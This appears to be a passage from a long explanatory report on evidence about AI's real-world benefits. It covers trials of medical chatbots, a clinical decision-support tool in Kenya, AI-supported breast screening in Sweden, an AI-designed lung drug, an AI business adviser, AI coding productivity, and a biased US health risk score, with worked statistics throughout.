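Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when a model had suggested it. On average, the models suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about half that share of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

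Developers usually measure medical ability with exam questions, and by that measure these models were capable. Bean and colleagues tested them on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions, while people using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. A defender of the claim that capable AI brings benefits can reply that the models were still not capable enough, because a good doctor asks about missing symptoms and makes clear which possibility is most urgent. That reply is fair if capability was defined in advance as how well a system helps an untrained person.

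Simulated patients did not reveal the problem either. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its success in a given scenario showed no relationship to real people's success in the same scenario.

The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The experiment also ended with a decision, so it did not measure health outcomes.

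Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it. Both groups did worse than the AI alone.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of academic training and often no senior doctor to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means the tool found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red warning covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it. An earlier version required officers to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

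In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 doctors rated the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error | Implied error rate, without and with the tool |
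|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

These figures cover seven weeks from the start of March. In February, officers with the tool had left red warnings unresolved almost as often as officers who could not see them. Penda then asked respected colleagues to coach the others, and told each officer how they compared with their peers. By the end, 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red warning, against 40% without it. Treatment errors were only 4.3% less common with the tool in February, which could have been chance, and 12.7% less common afterwards. Penda had also made the tool faster, but the language model was the same, so much of the improvement probably came from how the clinics used the tool.

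The doctors on the panel saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, it found 21.5% fewer treatment errors in visits with AI Consult than in those without it. They suggest that Goodhart's law may explain this larger reduction, because a language model had already helped shape the notes GPT-4.1 rated.

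Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. Among those it reached, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

Patients' choices can be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%). A clinic that judged its AI by how few patients went elsewhere might therefore reward it for inappropriate prescriptions.

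Two patients' deaths show how a correct warning can fail to help. A young adult with chest pain saw an officer who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running invisibly for comparison, and it flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination. The other patient, a baby with low oxygen, saw an officer who did have the tool. It recommended giving oxygen, but this was in the first month, when warnings did not always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the recommendation.

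OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are among the authors.

### Fewer errors, but the same number of failed treatments?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool in a stricter trial. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda free computing credits. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. They randomly assigned officers, rather than individual patients, to have the tool or not, because an officer who learned something from the tool with one patient could apply it to the next patient even without the tool.

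The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a mistake such as a missed diagnosis. Staff who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the cases.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the tool. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, including no effect.

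The raw percentages lean slightly against the tool, while the adjusted ratio leans towards it. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were in this trial. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 with it and 585 without.

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mild illness | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
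| Mostly serious illness | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 120 of 3,000 (4%) |
| Both together | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) |

In a hypothetical trial, the tool prevents a fifth of the failures in each clinic but looks harmful overall, because more of the patients it is used for attend the clinic that sees more serious illness. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

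### How many patients would it take?

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. A smaller effect could still be valuable. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would mean 1,600 fewer failed treatments a year. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient in the trial, or $16,000 for that many visits, though staff and software would add to the cost.

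A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' failure rates and d is the difference between them. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, p is 0.018 and d is 0.004, so n = 16 × 0.018 × 0.982 / 0.000016, or about 17,700 patients in each group.

That figure is too low because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients. The same adjustment here would raise the requirement to about 26,500 per group. Their trial had about 4,700 per group, which gave it a little over a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

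The two studies of AI Consult are therefore compatible. If 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and the trial would probably not have detected the change. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. The researchers considered extending the trial to do this but decided against it.

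The benefit may also really have been small or absent, perhaps because the tool improved the notes more than the care. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and were also more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. But they were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure.

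Officers also ignored much of the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Officers received no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, whereas the benefits in the earlier study grew after Penda began its coaching.

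The officers without the tool may also have learned from it. They shared clinics with colleagues who had it, and the trial started four days after the earlier study ended in the same network. During that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had it. This suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes, and any of them who later joined the control group could have continued to avoid them.

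Finally, outcomes may have had little room to improve. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up whatever the treatment. Penda had also spent years raising its standards, and according to Korom and colleagues, a simpler reminder system and other improvements had already increased its officers' compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The tool might do more good in a worse clinic, or over more than 14 days for conditions such as high blood pressure.

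The ignored warnings are the best documented of these explanations, because the panel examined them directly. But if the true benefit is small, the absence of a large one needs no explanation, and the trial cannot distinguish a small benefit from none.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

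With AI support, screening found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, up from 5.0), and radiologists had 44% less reading work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that false alarms did not rise significantly.

The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether screening benefits women than the number of tumours found, which may rise without making women better off. Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due, and they tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

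The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support did not make interval cancers more than 20% more common. It passed, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, but it did not establish that AI support makes these cancers less common. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but a difference of 11 among nearly 106,000 women could easily be chance. Invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers were also less common with AI support, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report those figures only descriptively.

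Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers do not fall. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, sensitivity would have reached 78% (6.4 / 8.16) even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, so most of the improvement did not depend on fewer interval cancers.

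Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Many would probably have been found at that screening, though finding them sooner may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The European panel thinks a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Successful early detection would produce this pattern, but harmless tumours are often small too, so longer follow-up is needed to tell whether the women benefited.

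Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, also points out that a randomised trial that found increased detection took place in one country and used one AI system.

Sweden has too few breast radiologists, and AI support reduced their reading work by 44% without a detectable loss of safety. This benefits patients even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, provided that hospitals use the saved time for other patients.

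### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. Existing drugs can slow the disease but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to look for a protein that a new drug could act on, and chose one called TNIK. It then used generative AI to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK.

| Stage | Who took part | How long it takes | Did AI shorten it? |
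|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Nobody | About 18 months | Probably by years |
| Phase 1, safety | 78 healthy people in the main trial | Depends on recruitment and monitoring | No clear evidence |
| Phase 2a, safety and early signs of benefit | 71 patients | 12 weeks of treatment each | No |
| Phase 3, proof of benefit | 320 patients planned | 52 weeks of treatment each | No |
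| From the start of phase 3 to approval | Regulators review the results | 3 to 4 years if all goes well, including phase 3 | No clear evidence |

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took 18 months to go from discovering the target to choosing a molecule for further development. This work commonly takes several years.

The phase 2a trial took place in China and compared three dosing schedules with a placebo. Its main result concerned forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks, while patients on the placebo lost 20.3. Patients with this disease normally lose capacity, so any gain is unusual.

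The result is also uncertain. The trial split 71 patients into four groups of about 18, so a few unusual patients could change a group's average a lot. The 98.4 millilitres come from the best of three dosing schedules, which makes a lucky result more likely. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial's purpose as testing safety and tolerability, and lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

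The phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that it will involve 47 centres in China and measure how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase 3 began, in 2029 or 2030, if conditions are favourable.

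If AI had found the molecule overnight, the drug would reach patients at most another 18 months sooner. Most of the remaining time goes to recruiting patients, waiting to see how their lungs change, and going through regulatory review. This fits Amodei's expectation that the speed of the outside world will limit progress in biology. He also hopes that AI-designed drugs will work so well that trials can be shorter. Rentosertib doesn't support that hope so far, because its phase 3 trial still treats each patient for a year.

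Insilico has also reported that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six measures. Those measures are proxies, so the result does not show that patients will breathe more easily or live longer.

### What the successes had

The Swedish screening software had all the information it needed because it only had to judge the mammogram, whereas a chatbot assessing a headache has only the information the patient chooses to type. The screening programme also acted on the software's score automatically, so a mammogram with a score of 4 went to one radiologist whether or not the radiologist trusted AI. AI Consult's warnings helped only if a busy officer changed a decision while the patient waited, sometimes after the officer had already explained the plan. Sweden also had a long-established system of further tests and cancer treatment for women with suspicious mammograms.

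*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI points out something in an image. It separates these tasks from open-ended ones, where a clinician must combine many kinds of information into a diagnosis and a plan. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, fits neither category, but like screening it doesn't require patients or doctors to understand the AI's reasoning, because a molecule's effect on the body doesn't depend on who or what designed it.

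Part of the contrast between success and failure comes from what researchers chose to measure.

| Study | Effect on decisions or detection | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, UK | Worse at naming conditions, no clear difference in choosing care | Not measured |
| AI Consult, 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference in how patients felt |
| AI Consult, 2026 | Better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes | No clear difference in treatment failure |
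| MASAI | 29% more cancers found, with 44% less reading | No clear difference in interval cancers, and deaths unknown |
| Rentosertib | Does not apply | Better lung capacity in one small group, with phase 3 under way |

AI Consult also looks like a success when judged by its effect on decisions. MASAI's results on health are as uncertain as AI Consult's, although both are encouraging. MASAI has a better reputation mainly because it saved so much skilled work without any sign of harm. AI Consult did not save time in the 2025 study, where the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

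The chatbot experiment differs because the benefit disappeared before anyone decided on treatment. It comes closest to being a case where an AI had a good objective and apparently sufficient capability but brought no benefit.

### Newer models

The chatbot experiment and both AI Consult studies used models far less capable than current ones. A newer model might ask more questions, give more consistent answers and say clearly which condition is most urgent. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether ordinary users would benefit.

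A newer version of AI software for breast screening improved mostly on cancers that radiologists could already find, which is a reason for caution. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the software on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not caught, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

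The most capable model may also be too slow. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and after some engineering, AI Consult gave advice in under three seconds on average. Models that reason for longer do better on hard medical questions, but Penda found that officers needed the advice before they had moved on. Faster hardware and better software may remove that obstacle, but officers could still ignore warnings and patients could still fail to mention symptoms such as snoring.

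Published trials will keep describing old models as long as AI improves faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and their paper appeared in February 2026. The collection took less than eight weeks, so another team could repeat the experiment with the same ten scenarios each time a major new model comes out.

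## Studies of AI in business and work

A business can measure success in several ways. A programmer who uses AI to write twice as much code has done more tasks, but her company delivers more only if it finishes more software, and earns more only if customers pay for that software. The extra money could go to her, to the company's owners, or to customers through lower prices. Many studies of AI at work count tasks because computers record them automatically, but of these measures, task counts are the weakest evidence that anyone is better off.

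### A business adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured income directly in a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Their businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet shops. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

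The researchers gave 322 of the owners unlimited use, through WhatsApp, of an adviser built on GPT-4. Owners asked it about everything from raising chickens to bankruptcy, and it answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. Its instructions described small Kenyan businesses so that it would, for example, suggest borrowing from family rather than raising venture capital.

The other 318 owners received a standard business guide. Earlier research had found that such guides have no effect, because people rarely read them, so the guide worked much like a placebo. If owners reported higher profits merely because researchers had given them something, both groups should have reported higher profits.

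Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four during the two months after it began. The researchers combined these into an index and measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the businesses' results varied. On average, owners with the adviser did 0.05 standard deviations better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This result is consistent with a small gain or a small loss, but not with a gain of 0.5, which experiments on writing and customer support had found.

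The average concealed opposite effects on stronger and weaker businesses.

| Business results before the trial | Effect of the adviser, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Rough effect on revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

Otis and colleagues announced this comparison before they analysed the results, so they did not find it by searching the data for a pattern. When they correct for the number of tests they ran, in the trial's online appendix, the loss among weaker businesses is still statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the gain among stronger ones is not (p = 0.09). The trial is therefore better evidence that the adviser hurt struggling owners than that it helped successful ones.

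Effects like these could raise total income and still leave poorer owners worse off. For example, if an owner who makes 8,000 shillings a month loses 10% and another who makes 30,000 gains 15%, their incomes become 7,200 and 34,500. Their combined income rises by almost 10%, but the richer owner now makes 4.8 times as much as the poorer one, up from 3.75.

### Why the advice hurt weaker businesses

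In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to the advice that owners chose to follow, not to differences in their questions or the adviser's answers.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes how business owners chose among an AI's suggestions. Every owner received both generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their business. Weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones.

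Cutting prices can easily reduce profit. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings, sells it for 100, and sells 100 of them a month, for a profit of 2,000. If it cuts the price to 90, it makes only 10 on each item and has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. If sales rise by half, to 150, its revenue grows from 10,000 to 13,500, but its profit falls to 1,500.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The adviser had no information about owners beyond what they typed, so the researchers could compare owners who had asked similar questions and estimate how its answers affected what they did next. They needed this comparison because owners who ask different questions might change their businesses in different ways whatever advice they get. However, they could not randomly assign which advice an owner followed. According to Columbia Business School, David Holtz,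 one of the researchers, thinks successful owners were better at recognising useful advice and knew how to act on it. They may also have had more money, which an owner needs up front to stock a new product but not to cut a price. A trial that gave some less successful owners a small grant and others help with choosing among the suggestions could show whether money or judgement mattered more.

The adviser had a reasonable objective and gave some good ideas, yet it left some of its users poorer. Members of the British public had similar trouble choosing among chatbots' medical suggestions. A newer adviser might ask about a shop's profit margin before suggesting price cuts, and researchers could repeat the trial to see whether that helps.

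### A company that wanted twice as much code

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. He would judge this by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the engineer merges it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the work of 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

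Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If an AI user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the user's output has grown 1.5 times and the coworkers' 1.2 times, so the estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. Their main estimate for the company is 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more.

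The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the method cannot rule out that those who used it more were about to become more productive anyway. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started, give average increases of just 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes at the company. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about the size of the increase.

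The median pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61, so developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, which is one way to meet a target for pull requests. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in output. They produced more new features, and their bug fixes grew faster than their total output. The growth in bug fixes could be good or bad, depending on whether the bugs were old or came from the AI's code, which He and colleagues could not determine.

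The extra work piled up at the review stage. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310, and the number with no human review has risen from about 11 to about 99. Developers have not had to reverse a larger share of their changes, so there is no sign so far that quality has suffered. But that measure would not detect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

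He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month over nine months, and much of its code was new. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the study follows the work only until code is merged, so it does not show whether customers received a better product or the company made more money.

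### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, supervised agents write code while the developer watches, and independent agents complete whole tasks alone.

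Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Comparing adopters with today's non-users would have been unreliable, because many people use AI without leaving any public trace. The main risk with the matching method is that people often try a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on activity, and the other raised it by 23%, far less than the AI agents did.

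| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The percentages also give every developer equal weight, and less active developers gained most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by 11%. The 180% therefore does not mean that the world's developers now produce 2.8 times as much.

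Demirer and colleagues explain why the gains shrink with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Code is of little use without somebody to check it and fit it into a product. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put in the same effort as before, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

(0.75 / A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

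The researchers chose the numbers in the formula to fit the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts that developers will change 1.54 times as many files, close to the actual figure of 1.51. If AI produced unlimited code, the first term would vanish, and developers would still change only 1.59 times as many files. When applied at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, the formula predicts that unlimited code would raise releases by 9.5%.

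Supervised agents have already exceeded that limit, with 20% more releases, because they help with some later stages as well as with writing code. The formula also assumes that companies don't move people between stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies move staff or money to the stages where work piles up, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company that did so might gain much more than the formula predicts.

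### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. Before agents became common, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. Google's app store and browser extension store also grew, but less sharply. Yet the larger monthly groups of new apps did not attract more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier, smaller groups had.

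Even if total app use stayed the same, people might benefit from switching to apps that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But the number of apps with at least ten ratings can grow even as their share falls. If 45,000 apps appear in a month and 21% of them get at least ten ratings, that makes 9,450 apps. If 100,000 appear and 14% do, that makes 14,000. Some users may therefore have found something better, even though most of the extra apps went almost unnoticed.

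The app store data cover the period when AI agents spread but have no comparison group, so they cannot prove that AI caused the rise in apps. They also cannot prove that the new apps were worse, since people may have had no extra time to look for apps, however good the new ones were. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, including most of the work a bank or hospital might pay for.

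New businesses show a similar pattern. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined the records of 12.8 million new firms in China and found that more people started companies after ChatGPT appeared, especially in places with more AI skills. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the entire increase. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that the quality of new ventures did not keep pace with their number, and that teams took a growing share of the highest rankings. AI seems to have done more to help people start a business or publish an app than to help them produce one that others want.

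### Who receives the gains

The studies disagree about which workers AI helps most. If AI helped any of the business owners in Kenya, it helped those who were already doing well. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research on about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced ones became more productive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, junior and senior engineers gained about equally, and managers who had written little code gained most. The tools improved a great deal between these studies, which may explain part of the difference. A programmer can also run code to see whether it works, whereas a shopkeeper may not know for weeks whether cutting prices was a mistake.

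None of the software studies measured pay. If a developer produces 50% more pull requests, her employer could give her a raise, keep the profit, or hire fewer developers. Economists disagree about whether AI has already reduced employment among young people in the jobs it does best. A fall in hiring is hard to attribute to AI because companies also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or when they hired too many people a few years earlier. Payroll records from similar firms that adopted AI at different times would help separate these causes.

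The bottlenecks that limit AI's benefits may also protect workers' incomes. As long as people must check a company's software before its release, good reviewers are valuable, and AI makes them more valuable by producing more code to check. If AI learns to review code reliably, the company will release more software and need its reviewers less. Customers would gain, but the reviewers would lose some bargaining power, which is how the intelligence curse that Drago and Laine describe would begin.

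### A delay or a lasting limit?

Optimists can reply that important technologies often take decades to raise productivity, as electric motors did. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Research cited by He and colleagues shows that companies' spending on computers between the 1970s and 1990s paid off only when they also reorganised work, trained people in new skills and let more employees make decisions. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to reorganise by handing much of its code review to AI.

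The comparison with electricity and computers shows that large benefits can follow a slow start, but it is no evidence that they will. People remember those two technologies because they eventually succeeded. A technology that never raised productivity much would have looked the same in its early years.

Better models seem to help with tasks. Among early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits fell, levelled off and then rose sharply when a stronger model appeared in November 2025. In another study, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience at their company. When they tested a false release date in a month with no new model, they found as large an effect as for the real dates. Neither study shows that a better model increased the use of finished software.

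Several years of data on the same businesses could distinguish a delay from a lasting limit.

| What to measure | If the benefits are only delayed | If the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Releases and sales at software companies that have reorganised around AI | They begin to catch up with the growth in code | They stay far behind, even with enough reviewers |
| Use of new apps after two or three years | It grows as people discover the good ones | It stays flat while the number of apps keeps rising |
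| Profits of weaker businesses with a newer AI adviser | The losses disappear as the advice and the owners improve | Owners still choose advice that harms them |
| Output per hour in industries that use AI heavily | It grows faster than in similar industries that use AI less | It grows at about the same rate |

The last row matters most for whole economies. Faster growth across many industries would make Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect hard to defend. Settling the question with national statistics will be slow, though, because industries that use AI heavily differ from others in many other ways.

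A company could learn sooner by running an experiment in which it gave all its teams the same AI tools, randomly chose half to receive extra reviewers and a new way of working, and measured how much finished software from each group customers used a year later. If the reorganised teams did better, the old way of working was holding the others back. If they did not, the company would need to consider other explanations, perhaps that customers did not want more software.

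## Records of algorithms used in public services and health care

People who live on welfare payments cannot switch to another welfare agency if they dislike its software, as a company's customers usually can. When public services and health systems use algorithms, it therefore matters who can object to the results as well as who benefits. Useful public records exist for four systems: a score for choosing patients in the United States, a debt scheme in Australia, a cash programme in Togo, and a chatbot with the title of minister in Albania.

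Most of these systems are far simpler than current AI. The Australian scheme relied on dividing one number by another, and the American and Togolese systems made statistical predictions about people from existing records. These cases are good evidence about objectives and institutions, but they cannot show what a much more capable system would do in the same role.

### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

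US health systems offer extra help to some patients with complicated illnesses and use commercial software to choose them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*, examined one such product. It covered about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. The health systems wanted to find people who were going to get sick, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care. The health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

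The software predicted costs accurately. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the White patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimates how much help Black patients need.

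Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates. One candidate, Ruth, cannot take time off work to see a doctor, so her care costs less than would be expected for someone with her illnesses.

| Patient | Serious illnesses | Spending next year | Chosen by spending? | Chosen by illness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karen | 4 | $12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Paul | 2 | $9,000 | Yes | No |
| Ruth | 4 | $7,000 | No | Yes |

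A more accurate forecast would not help Ruth, because $7,000 is already the correct answer to the question the software's makers set. As in the proxy theorem, the problem comes from what the objective leaves out.

In the data, Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, that would be 465 Black patients instead of 177. If the number of places stayed the same, 288 healthier patients would lose theirs, so the biased score helped some people at the expense of others who needed the help more.

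The 46.5% figure applies only if the whole gap disappears, and a new target might not close it completely. Predicting illness instead of spending would put Ruth ahead of Paul, but a count of illnesses is also a proxy. Doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, and Ruth, who seldom sees a doctor, may have a fifth illness that nobody has found. Results from tests that every patient receives would be a fairer basis for the score, though more expensive to collect.

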